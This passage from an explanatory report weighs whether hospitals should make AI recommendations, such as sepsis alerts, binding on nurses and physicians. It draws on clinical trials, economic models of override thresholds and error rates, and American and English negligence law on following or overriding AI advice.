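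None of these studies varied only how binding an AI's advice was. The Kenyan trial compared AI with no AI, and the hard-stop trial replaced a pharmacist's call with a computer block. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) came closer, using rule-based software to compare an alert that required a response with one that did not. But one alert was custom-made and the other commercial, so the required response was not the only difference. To test this with a sepsis model, researchers would need to show every ward the same flag and randomly vary whether nurses could dismiss it freely, had to give a reason or needed a physician's approval.

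### How the cost of being wrong changes the decision

Economic theory gives a partial answer for now. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who chooses between a safe and a risky action after software recommends one. The person and the organisation both want to avoid errors, but the person faces an extra penalty for an error made against the recommendation. For example, a physician might face an audit or criticism for skipping a test that the software had advised. The penalty can also be psychological, if people judge their own losses against the recommendation.

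When overriding carries an extra burden, a recommendation gives the clinician useful information but also makes them prefer to follow it, which doesn't help. As the burden grows, clinicians follow the software more often, and the organisation's results stay the same or get worse because clinicians stop using information that only they have. In some cases the organisation would do better to give no recommendation at all.

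A simplified version of the model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of L, whether the nurse follows the flag or overrides it. If she overrides it wrongly, she also bears a further loss of λ from blame. Let q be the chance that overriding is right.

If she follows the flag, she is wrong with probability q, so her expected cost is qL. If she overrides it, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, and her expected cost is (1 − q)(L + λ). She overrides only if the second cost is lower, which means

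q > (L + λ) / (2L + λ)

| Extra cost of a wrong override (λ) | How sure she must be before she overrides |
|---|---|
| None | More than 1/2 |
| Equal to L | More than 2/3 |
| Three times L | More than 4/5 |
| Eight times L | More than 9/10 |

If 100 flags each have a 60% chance of being wrong, overriding them all would produce about 40 errors and following them all about 60. With no extra blame, the nurse overrides. If λ equals L, 60% is below her threshold of two-thirds, so she follows every flag and patients suffer about 20 more errors. She has judged the flags correctly and still follows them, so automation bias plays no part.

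The hospital can restore the threshold to one-half by adding the same penalty for wrongly following the flag. Both sides of the comparison then contain L + λ, which cancels out. This is another reason to review the flags a nurse followed as closely as the ones she overrode.

Equal penalties work only if the two errors do equal harm, and in sepsis they often do not. Suppose missing an infection does four units of harm and treating a patient who has none does one. The nurse should then override a recommendation to treat only if she is more than 80% sure the patient has no infection. If the hospital adds a penalty of one unit to each error, the totals become five and two, and her threshold falls to about 71%, so she overrides too readily. To keep the threshold at 80%, the penalties need to be proportional to the harm, such as four units for a missed infection and one for unnecessary treatment.

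The time an override takes can deter clinicians, as blame can. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a rule-based system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that required physicians to enter a password to override alerts. A password or a telephone call takes time even when the override is right. If an error causes a loss of L either way and the time is worth t to the nurse, she overrides only when the probability that she is right exceeds 1/2 + t/(2L). When t is a fifth of L, she must be more than 60% sure. When t is as large as L, she never overrides, although the policy still permits it. Fair reviews afterwards cannot give her back this time, so the hospital has to make the override quicker.

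McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest changing the software's advice. If people follow one recommendation too readily, the software should give it less often, and it can answer "don't know" when it is least certain. A sepsis model could flag only high scores and mark the middle range as uncertain, so that nurses could judge those patients without having to override a recommendation. Their analysis is theoretical, however, and assumes that people know how reliable the software is and calculate the odds correctly, which a ward nurse usually has neither the figures nor the time to do.

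### Limiting delays, workarounds and empty reasons

The delays in Philadelphia lasted days, although prescribers could lift the block with one telephone call. Some prescribers apparently abandoned the order instead of calling. A pharmacist who reviewed every blocked order at the end of the shift would probably have caught most of these cases. With a sepsis protocol, the more urgent danger is that staff give a treatment while the nurse waits for permission to withhold it. The hospital can let her hold the fluid until a physician replies, and can also name a second person to call.

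Hard stops also need accurate alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that more than half of older patients taking two or more drugs triggered an alert in a widely used rule-based system. Only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. If every alert had been a hard stop, ten prescribers would have had to seek permission for every one who needed to change something. Penda had a similar problem during testing. Red alerts kept appearing for missing details of a patient's history, so it relaxed the threshold.

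Workarounds are harder to see, particularly when the AI reads clinicians' notes. A clinician at Penda could turn a red warning green by changing either the treatment or the note, and both improved the left-in-red rate. By the end of the study, clinicians at the best-performing tenth percentile had a rate of zero. They may have been excellent clinicians, or they may have learned which phrases turned the warning green. The physicians who rated the records could not always have told the difference, because they were reading the same notes. To find out, a clinic would have to compare some notes with laboratory results or ask the patients.

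The rankings also had little effect on the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates, who got worse towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally lost interest. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the warning came too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

The easiest workaround is to give an empty justification. The American antibiotic trial asked for reasons in the clinician's own words, according to EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections*. This makes clinicians think about what they are writing. Choosing from a menu is quicker and the answers are easier to analyse, but it tempts people to pick whichever one lets them proceed. The Philadelphia trial is somewhat reassuring, since only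 one reason lifted the block without a call, and prescribers used it only seven times.

A short menu of reasons for overriding a sepsis flag could include "other cause likely", "already treated" and "physician assessing now", with space for a sentence. Someone then has to read a sample of the answers and compare them with what happened to the patients. If forty nurses in a month choose "other cause likely" for patients who have just had albuterol, the hospital should probably fix the alert before questioning the nurses.

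The Philadelphia researchers checked for delayed treatment every month, and an ethics board could stop the study. A hospital that makes an AI protocol binding as ordinary policy may have neither safeguard. It would need to name someone to count delayed and unnecessary treatments and give that person the authority to switch the rule off.

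## When would patients do better if clinicians had to follow the AI?

A binding rule can delay treatment and lead clinicians to work around it, but a hospital might accept both problems if its clinicians reject good advice more often than bad. On this argument, letting nurses dismiss accurate flags protects the nurses' freedom but harms patients. Hospitals already limit judgment in this way where a test is reliable enough. If the laboratory finds that a unit of blood is incompatible with a patient, a nurse who disagrees still cannot transfuse it.

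### Counting good and bad overrides

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share p of cases. Clinicians who are free to override it correct a share d of its errors, but they also reject a share f of its correct outputs. If everyone must follow the AI, the error rate is simply p. If clinicians may override it, the error rate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first part is the AI errors that clinicians miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Discretion therefore leads to fewer errors only if

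p·d > (1 − p)·f

The table assumes that clinicians catch half of the AI's errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly override a tenth of its correct outputs (f = 0.1).

| AI's error rate (p) | Errors per 1,000 patients if clinicians must follow it | Errors per 1,000 patients if they may override it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 108 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 |
| 20% | 200 | 180 |
| 40% | 400 | 260 |

Letting clinicians overrule the AI raises the error rate from 10% to 14% with the second AI and lowers it from 20% to 18% with the third. The two policies have the same error rate when the AI is wrong in one case in six.

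The case for compliance therefore gets stronger as AI improves. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, patients do better under discretion only if clinicians wrongly override no more than about 1% of its correct outputs. Clinicians would presumably override this AI less often than a less accurate one, but f would have to fall far below 10%.

Clinicians who see the AI's output and can override it may make fewer errors than the AI alone, so showing that the AI beats unaided clinicians isn't enough to justify making it binding. For example, the AI might be wrong in 20% of cases and unaided clinicians in 30%, while the same clinicians are wrong in only 18% when they can see its output and override it.

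When there are only two possible answers, such as sepsis or no sepsis, discretion does better if more than half of all overrides are right. Reviewers judged most overrides of drug-safety alerts appropriate, so on a simple count discretion did better there. But clinicians who rejected an AI's reading of ear images reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of 104 cases. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 71, since there are more than two possible ear diagnoses, but the result hardly favours discretion.

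### When one error does more harm than the other

The formula counts a missed infection and an unnecessary blood test as one error each. To account for harm, the left side can be multiplied by the average harm of the AI errors that clinicians correct, and the right side by the average harm of the errors they introduce. With the AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, clinicians correct 50 errors per 1,000 patients and introduce 90. Patients still do better when clinicians have discretion if the corrected errors are, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the introduced ones. That could happen if clinicians mostly correct gross mistakes, such as giving fluid to a dialysis patient, which Adam Hart refused to do in Nevada, and mostly introduce errors in borderline cases.

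With a sepsis flag, by contrast, a wrong override usually does more harm than unnecessary treatment, because it leaves an infection untreated. If missing an infection is four times as harmful as treating a patient who has none, as assumed earlier, and d and f stay at 0.5 and 0.1, compulsory treatment does better only if at least 56% of flags are right. Neither the Epic Sepsis Model (12%) nor TREWS (about 38%, based on clinicians' confirmations) reaches that threshold.

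But if missing an infection is ten times as harmful, only a third of flags have to be right, and TREWS would barely meet that threshold. Two hospitals with the same software and equally skilled nurses could therefore adopt opposite policies because they weigh the harms differently. A hospital that makes a flag binding should at least write down the ratio of harms it has assumed.

### AI alone, on paper and in practice

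The best evidence for requiring compliance comes from recent experiments with written cases. Judging by the counts that Chanda and colleagues published for their 46 physicians, the language model answered 14 of the 16 questions correctly (87.5%), while the physicians reached only 82.6% even after seeing its answers. They rightly declined to adopt the model's answer 31 times and wrongly declined 61 times. If they had been required to accept every answer, they would have made 92 errors in 736 responses, compared with about 128 when they could choose.

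An older trial by Goh and colleagues found a wider gap. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on six written cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% with conventional resources only. The trial did not establish why physicians gained so little. Today's models are stronger than GPT-4, which probably lowers p, but d and f also depend on the clinicians, so researchers would have to measure them again.

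Written cases also make the software look better than it would on the ward. Whoever wrote the case has already talked to the patient, chosen the relevant facts and put them into clear sentences. On the ward, somebody has to notice a detail such as a dialysis catheter before the software can take it into account.

In breast screening, how AI compares with radiologists can depend on the setting. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a systematic review that compared them using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. In studies where radiologists read a test set of ordinary digital mammograms, the AI's AUC was 0.87 and the radiologists' was 0.81. But the two performed about equally when researchers compared the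 AI with the readings that radiologists had made during actual screening. Radiologists may do better at their normal work than in an experiment, where they often lack earlier images and nobody's health depends on the answer.

Evidence from routine care rarely shows whether the clinician or the AI was right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Individual radiologists varied widely, from rejecting half of the findings to accepting nearly all of them. Patients' mortality did not change. The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable,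 or that they had stopped checking it carefully.

Software already performs some narrow tasks without a clinician checking its results. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye, without a specialist's review. It detected the disease in 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. The task suits automation because the question is fixed and the image contains most of what is needed to answer it, whereas neither is true when a patient is deteriorating on a ward.

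### Why good advice did not help radiologists

The most detailed comparison of AI alone, clinicians alone and clinicians with AI used chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed 227 radiologists past patients' X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the clinical history. Most of the conditions the radiologists assessed have no definitive test, so accuracy meant agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

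The AI used only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, although their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the specialists' answer by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

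log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds)

In this equation, d is a weight, unrelated to the share of errors corrected above. A reader who used both sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI 0.26. If the AI's prediction alone should have multiplied the odds of disease by eight, a typical radiologist acted as if it multiplied them by about 1.7.

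The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance of disease when the usual rate is 15%. A radiologist raises her estimate in response. But if she has already noticed the shadow behind the AI's prediction, the prediction adds little, and a figure of only 30% may even be reassuring. The AI's advice helped when it confidently predicted that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and on average the two effects cancelled out.

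The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, valuing a radiologist's time at about $10 per patient. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung that can indicate pneumonia), the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, but missing pneumonia plausibly costs far more. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

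These results support binding AI for about half the cases. They offer much less support for showing radiologists a prediction they can ignore, which is how hospitals normally use such tools. Better training could change that, because a radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment would outperform the AI. The algorithm dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI.

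### What strict adherence would do for stroke patients

Economists have studied the same question with a much simpler tool. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes strokes about five times as likely. Warfarin prevents many of them but can cause dangerous bleeding. Guidelines recommend the CHADS2 score to help physicians decide whom to treat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age of at least 75 and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. Physicians can ignore the score, as they can an advisory AI recommendation.

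Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, examined about 113,000 patients and nearly 5,800 physicians in the US veterans' health system. Physicians who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases. To find out whether they had good reasons, the researchers used machine learning on eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin would reduce different patients' stroke risk.

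In the 2021 revision of the paper, physicians appeared to choose patients for warfarin about as well as a random rule would. If they wrote the same number of prescriptions but gave them to the patients with the highest scores, they would prevent 18% more strokes for each bleed they caused. A rule based on all the machine learning results would raise the gain to 24%. Simply making every physician aware of the score would yield a gain of 1%. This is strong evidence for requiring physicians to follow the rule, since it suggests that the problem was their disagreement with it and that education would hardly change that.

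The same economists have since qualified it heavily. In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) point out that the score measures the risk of stroke but not the risk of bleeding. Patients who would benefit most from warfarin also tend to be the most likely to bleed. The trials were too small to show whether warfarin causes more bleeding harm in these patients, so the researchers considered two possibilities.

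If the extra bleeding is unrelated to how much a patient gains, strict adherence to the score looks good and no physician does better than the score. But if it is proportional to a patient's existing risk, strict adherence can do worse than choosing patients at random, and more than 90% of physicians do better than the score. Physicians seem to have been weighing bleeding risk, although following the score did not require it.

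Neither version is final, since the first is a working paper without peer review and the second is a conference presentation. But the reversal shows how easily researchers can mistake useful knowledge for error when a treatment's benefit is easier to measure than its harm. A hospital evaluating a sepsis protocol could make the same mistake if it counted timely antibiotics but not patients with fluid in their lungs.

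### Objections, and how far the replies go

A binding rule also covers patients whom the developers hardly studied. Patients in the warfarin trials had an average bleeding risk of 2.7%, compared with 5.0% among the veterans. Complicated patients are not rare either, since a fifth of people on Medicare have five or more chronic conditions. Supporters of a binding rule can reply that clinicians also make more mistakes with unusual patients, and that a hospital can first check the AI on its own records. That check works for groups large enough to test. A small hospital may see only a few dialysis patients with suspected sepsis in a year, and should exclude them from the rule until it has better evidence.

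Clinicians also have information that the software lacks. For the man with asthma, the albuterol is probably in the medication record, so a better model could account for it, but his remark that he feels better probably isn't recorded anywhere. The X-ray experiment found a modest benefit from such context. However, a nurse who has more information than the AI may use it badly and still reach a worse conclusion. This objection is weakest when the missing fact is decisive, as with the dialysis catheter. A hospital could let a short list of such facts suspend the protocol automatically, without treating every doubt as a reason to override.

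A more basic difficulty is that patients want different things. One person with atrial fibrillation dreads a disabling stroke and will accept a high risk of bleeding, while another has watched a relative die of a bleed and will not. Abaluck and colleagues' later analysis includes a separate term for how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, and the best treatment for a given patient depends on it. A hospital cannot learn from outcome data what value a particular patient would choose, so better accuracy alone cannot justify requiring clinicians to follow the AI's treatment recommendations. A hospital could still require clinicians to accept the AI's risk estimate and share it with the patient, while leaving the choice of treatment to the clinician and patient. In an emergency with an unconscious patient, a default based on what most people would want is easier to defend.

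When thousands of clinicians follow one system, they repeat its mistakes. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez also describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of illness, and because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it left many of them out. When a simulation used a direct measure of illness instead, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A clinician who sees one patient at a time can't detect this kind of error.

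The economist Charles Manski argues in VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement* that no analysis of patients' welfare supports the common assumption that adherence to guidelines is better for society than leaving decisions to clinicians. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, he also thinks variation in treatment is valuable when nobody knows which treatment is best. If some clinicians treat and others wait, the worse choice harms fewer patients at once, and clinicians can compare the results to learn which choice was better.

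Repeating the same error across patients does not by itself increase the average number of errors. An AI that is wrong in 10% of cases causes 100 errors per 1,000 patients, whether those errors are alike or varied. A shared error is also easier to correct once someone finds it, because one repair to the AI fixes it everywhere, whereas clinicians each have to unlearn their own mistakes. Finding it is harder when every clinician follows the AI, because no patients are treated differently for comparison. A hospital could keep a comparison group by letting clinicians on a few randomly chosen wards override the AI.

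Skill loss is a slower danger. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Sánchez notes that the patients or the season may have changed between the two periods, and that the study does not show whether the loss lasts. He searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

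The Polish endoscopists were using AI as an aid, so advice that clinicians are free to ignore may also weaken their skills, and the result is not specifically an argument against compulsion. In terms of the formula, less skilled clinicians catch fewer AI errors and wrongly override more correct outputs, which makes discretion perform worse over time. Skill loss could therefore strengthen the case for requiring compliance, as long as the AI is working. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, similar AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain much larger than the Polish loss.

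Clinicians' loss of skill becomes serious when the computers fail, when the rule doesn't cover a patient, or when someone has to judge whether the AI is still accurate. A hospital with a binding rule therefore needs clinicians who regularly work without the AI, and it should test their unaided performance. It would have to weigh the time this takes against the benefits of compliance.

### Rules that bind only part of the decision

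One compromise is to make the AI's recommendations binding only when it is confident. In the invented example below, the AI is confident for 700 of 1,000 patients, with an error rate of 5%, and uncertain for the other 300, with an error rate of 30%. As before, clinicians catch half its errors and wrongly override a tenth of its correct recommendations.

| Policy | Errors among the 700 | Errors among the 300 | Total |
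|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 35 | 90 | 125 |
| Clinicians may always override | 84 | 66 | 150 |
| Follow it when confident, override when uncertain | 35 | 66 | 101 |

The mixed rule works better than either of the others because it relies on the AI and the clinician where each is stronger. It depends on the AI's confidence reliably tracking its accuracy, which the hospital has to keep checking. In the asthma case, the sepsis score might be binding above a very high threshold and advisory in the range that albuterol and steroids could explain.

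In Sweden's MASAI trial, staff followed the AI on how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read each one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that the AI scored every examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still decided whether to call the woman back.

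*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for nearly 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which radiologists might have missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. Reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. The AI both assigned the readers and marked the images, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

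A software update can change the effect of such a rule even if its wording stays the same. On Norwegian screening data, an older version of the AI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A hospital that updated the software but kept the threshold at 10 would send a different group of women to a second reader, so it should repeat its checks before installing an update.

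A rule can also bind clinicians only when the AI raises a concern. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. A low score could not clear a woman whom a radiologist was worried about. An equivalent rule for sepsis would require a physician to examine any patient the AI flagged, but a low score would never prevent a nurse from calling a physician.

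The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a more general version, the rule of disagreement. The decision stands if the clinician and the AI agree, and a second human gives an opinion if they don't. This way, nobody has to decide in advance whether the clinician or the AI is usually right.

The rule's value depends on how often the second clinician is right. Suppose, as before, that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, d is 0.5 and f is 0.1. In 1,000 cases, the clinician and the AI agree on 50 wrong answers, which the rule cannot catch, and disagree 140 times. If the second clinician settles three-quarters of the disputes correctly, 35 further errors remain, making 85 in total. Compulsory agreement with the AI results in 100 errors, and free override results in 140. To do better than compulsion, the second clinician has to be right in more than about 64% of disputes. The disputed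 cases are the harder ones, and a colleague from the same department may share the first clinician's blind spots.

A second opinion also differs from the permission required at level 5, where a physician might approve the nurse's request to stop the sepsis protocol without examining the patient. Under the rule of disagreement, the physician judges the case afresh, ideally before hearing which answer came from the nurse and which from the software. The hospital therefore has to provide someone who can do this quickly at any hour.

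## What does negligence law ask of a clinician who follows or overrides AI?

A hospital can decide what its staff must do about a sepsis flag, but if a patient sues, a court decides whether the staff were negligent. Judges and juries consider whether the clinician acted reasonably on what she knew at the time, not whether she or the software turned out to be right. The nurse looking after the man with asthma could therefore dismiss a correct flag without being negligent, or be negligent in following a wrong one.

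A court would compare her with a reasonably careful nurse, not with a physician. Much of the argument would concern whether she went back to the bedside, what she told the physician on call, and how soon. If the man recovered fully, he would have no negligence claim, no matter how carelessly she had handled the flag.

### Eight outcomes for a physician

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, analysed how American malpractice law would treat a physician who receives advice from AI. The table applies their eight scenarios to an invented choice between a standard and an unusually high dose of a drug, only one of which suits the patient.

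| AI recommends | Is the AI right? | Physician's response | Result for the patient | Is the physician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Follows | No harm | No |
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejects, gives the high dose | Harm | Yes |
| Standard dose | No | Follows | Harm | No |
| Standard dose | No | Rejects, gives the high dose | No harm | No |
| High dose | Yes | Follows | No harm | No |
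| High dose | Yes | Rejects, gives the standard dose | Harm | No |
| High dose | No | Follows | Harm | Yes |
| High dose | No | Rejects, gives the standard dose | No harm | No |

In half of these scenarios the patient is not harmed and so has no grounds to sue. These include the scenario where the physician ignores both the AI and normal practice and happens to be right.

If the standard dose harms the patient, the physician is probably not liable, because competent colleagues would have given the same care, even if she ignored a correct AI recommendation for the high dose. If she gives the high dose and it harms the patient, she is probably liable. The AI's recommendation does not excuse her, because it does not make an unusual treatment standard.

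The AI's advice therefore never changes the legal result in the table. Price and colleagues concluded that AI is legally safest "as a confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They regretted this because it gives physicians a reason to ignore AI when it could improve on ordinary care.

The table is based on a single standard treatment, but the sepsis guidelines allow more than one. Either examining the man with asthma and waiting or treating him at once could be standard care. A court would then look mainly at how the team reached its decision.

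### When AI advice becomes part of the standard

Two results in the table could change if physicians come to rely on AI. A physician who harmed a patient by following unusual AI advice might gain a defence, and one who harmed a patient by rejecting good AI advice might no longer have one. In a passage that HealthExec quoted, Price and colleagues expected the new defence to come first.

Many American courts protect a physician who follows a "respectable minority" of the profession. Once enough respected physicians rely on an AI tool, others can rely on it too, even if most of the profession does not. The same rule later protects physicians who keep using the older method after most have moved on.

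AI will probably become part of the standard of care at different times in different specialties. Approval by a regulator or a recommendation in a guideline would help show that a tool is acceptable, but courts mostly learn the standard from expert witnesses who describe what competent clinicians do. Medical Economics (2025) reports on focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. The sample is small and limited to one specialty, but surgeons like these would be the expert witnesses in a surgical case.

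The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law in 2024. A restatement organizes judge-made law and sometimes tries to improve it, and state courts choose whether to adopt it. This one defines reasonable care as what similar clinicians regard as competent in the circumstances, which can differ from what they usually do. Custom still carries great weight, but juries have more room to find a common practice outdated.

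In a state that adopts the restatement, a patient could argue that it was incompetent to ignore a well-proven AI tool even if most physicians did. A physician who adopted the tool early would also have a stronger defense for using it when few colleagues did.

Courts have occasionally held clinicians to a higher standard than customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Other states have mostly declined to follow that decision. The court stressed that the test was cheap and harmless. A patient could argue that running an AI model on existing records is too, but could not argue that about giving two litres of fluid because of the result.

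Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that the law could push physicians too far towards AI. They expect that once software diagnoses more accurately than physicians, the standard of care will rise until physicians have to use it. Overruling it would then be legally risky, and hospitals would save money by leaving more decisions to it. Physicians would gradually lose the skill to diagnose without it, so fewer could notice when its accuracy declined as patients and treatments changed. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau suggest changing the law to keep physicians meaningfully involved.

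This pressure will probably build slowly, because under the respectable-minority rule physicians who prefer older methods would keep their defence for years. But the rule protects only clinicians who can choose their methods. A nurse whose hospital has made the flag binding has little choice, even if a respectable minority of nurses elsewhere work differently.

### The hospital's policy as evidence

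A patient's lawyer will normally ask for the hospital's sepsis protocol. In most US states, the jury may consider such a protocol as evidence of the standard of care, but can decide that careful practice required more or less than the protocol did.

The best-known decision is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). A college football player broke his leg, the cast cut off his circulation, and he lost part of the leg. The Supreme Court of Illinois let the jury consider the hospital's bylaws, accreditation standards and state regulations, but held that none of them settled what the law required. It also said the jury could fault the nurses for not checking the leg often enough and for not taking the problem to hospital authorities when the physician failed to act. Under that reasoning, a nurse who thinks a protocol is harming her patient may have to take the problem further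 if the physician doesn't respond.

Some states are more restrictive. In *Gallagher v. Detroit-Macomb Hospital Association* (1988), the Michigan Court of Appeals refused to treat a hospital's internal rules as its legal duty. It reasoned that hospitals would otherwise abandon rules meant to protect patients, for fear that lawyers would use them in court. Virginia's courts have also traditionally excluded private rules as evidence of the standard of care. Even in these states, a lawyer may be able to use a policy for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness.

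Where the jury does see the policy, an expert usually has to connect it to ordinary good practice, because a hospital may set a stricter rule than the law does. If the hospital's protocol requires a nurse to reassess a patient within 15 minutes, and most careful nurses would take up to an hour, a nurse who takes 30 minutes has broken the rule without necessarily being negligent.

Breaking a mandatory protocol can still damage her defence. Suppose the protocol says she must start the fluid, she waits, and the man dies of sepsis. His family can show the jury that her own employer thought the rule necessary, and that she knew it and broke it, without first proving that the AI was reliable. She then has to explain why she broke it. Her explanation is good if she examined him, noted his heart failure and the albuterol, and called a physician, but poor if she closed the flag without going to see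 him. If the protocol had said "consider fluids" instead of "must start fluids", she could say that the hospital had asked her to use her judgment.

Obeying the policy may not excuse her either. A hospital can write an unreasonable protocol, and a licensed nurse has her own duty to question treatment she believes is unsafe. If she gives 2.1 litres to a man whose chart lists heart failure, and continues while he struggles to breathe, a jury could blame her even though she followed every step. The protocol would still help her, because it is some evidence of what other nurses would have done and it shows that the hospital shares responsibility.

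### How advisory wording moves the exposure

A hospital that makes AI output advisory gives its clinicians more freedom and can also argue in court that the clinician made the decision. Software companies already use that argument. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Mello and Guha, 2024), describes a case in which it worked.

In the Alabama case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), physicians followed a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as normal despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The claim that the physicians should have questioned the output or reached the right conclusion themselves could go to trial. But the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the developer's licence gave physicians the final decision and the developer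 was not a healthcare provider under state law.

A hospital would benefit most from similar wording when the clinician is an independent contractor, because it could argue that it neither employed her nor told her what to do. The wording helps much less when an employed nurse injures a patient, because the hospital usually has to pay for her negligence however much discretion she had. It could still use the wording to justify disciplining her.

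If managers circulated monthly lists of late antibiotics with each nurse's name, the patient's lawyer could use the lists to show that nurses were under pressure to follow the flag, even though the written policy made it optional. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that asks physicians only to check an AI system's conclusions and then gives them more patients because checking is quick. The physicians have no time to check properly, yet they remain the official decision-makers. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that such physicians become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for a workflow the clinic designed.

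### Proving that the decision caused the harm

Even a careless override leads to damages only if it caused harm. Suppose a man with sepsis had a 40% chance of surviving with prompt antibiotics, but a nurse's negligent delay reduced it to 25%, and he died. Under the traditional rule, his family would lose the case because he would probably have died even with prompt treatment.

Courts disagree about whether that is fair. Texas kept the traditional rule in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993). In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Massachusetts allowed patients to claim for the lost chance itself, which in this example would be worth 15% of the full damages. England's highest court rejected such a claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). The same override could therefore lead to damages in Massachusetts but not in Texas or England.

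If a wrong flag leads to a harmful treatment, hospitals and developers can also argue that a trained professional had the chance to stop it, and that her failure to override the flag broke the chain of causation between the flag and the injury. American lawyers call an event that breaks this chain a superseding cause.

A weakness of the argument is that a second person's negligence generally does not free the first wrongdoer from liability if it was a foreseeable result of the first mistake. Because of automation bias, a developer that sells a sepsis alarm should expect some tired nurses to believe a wrong flag. A hospital with a binding rule is in an even worse position, because it can hardly call it unforeseeable that a nurse obeyed its order.

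The argument is stronger when the clinician missed something obvious. If a nurse had seen the dialysis catheter in the Nevada case and given the fluid anyway, a developer could say that no software company should have to plan for that mistake. But juries can usually divide responsibility among several defendants, and states differ on whether each pays only its own share or one can be made to pay the full amount.

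### What the hospital may have to answer for

A hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence. For physicians who are independent contractors, many courts apply a rule called apparent authority. In Minnesota, for example, a hospital can be liable for a contractor's negligence if it presented the physician as acting on its behalf and the patient relied on that. Some courts have required patients to prove that they would have refused treatment had they known the physician was a contractor, but the trend is against this.

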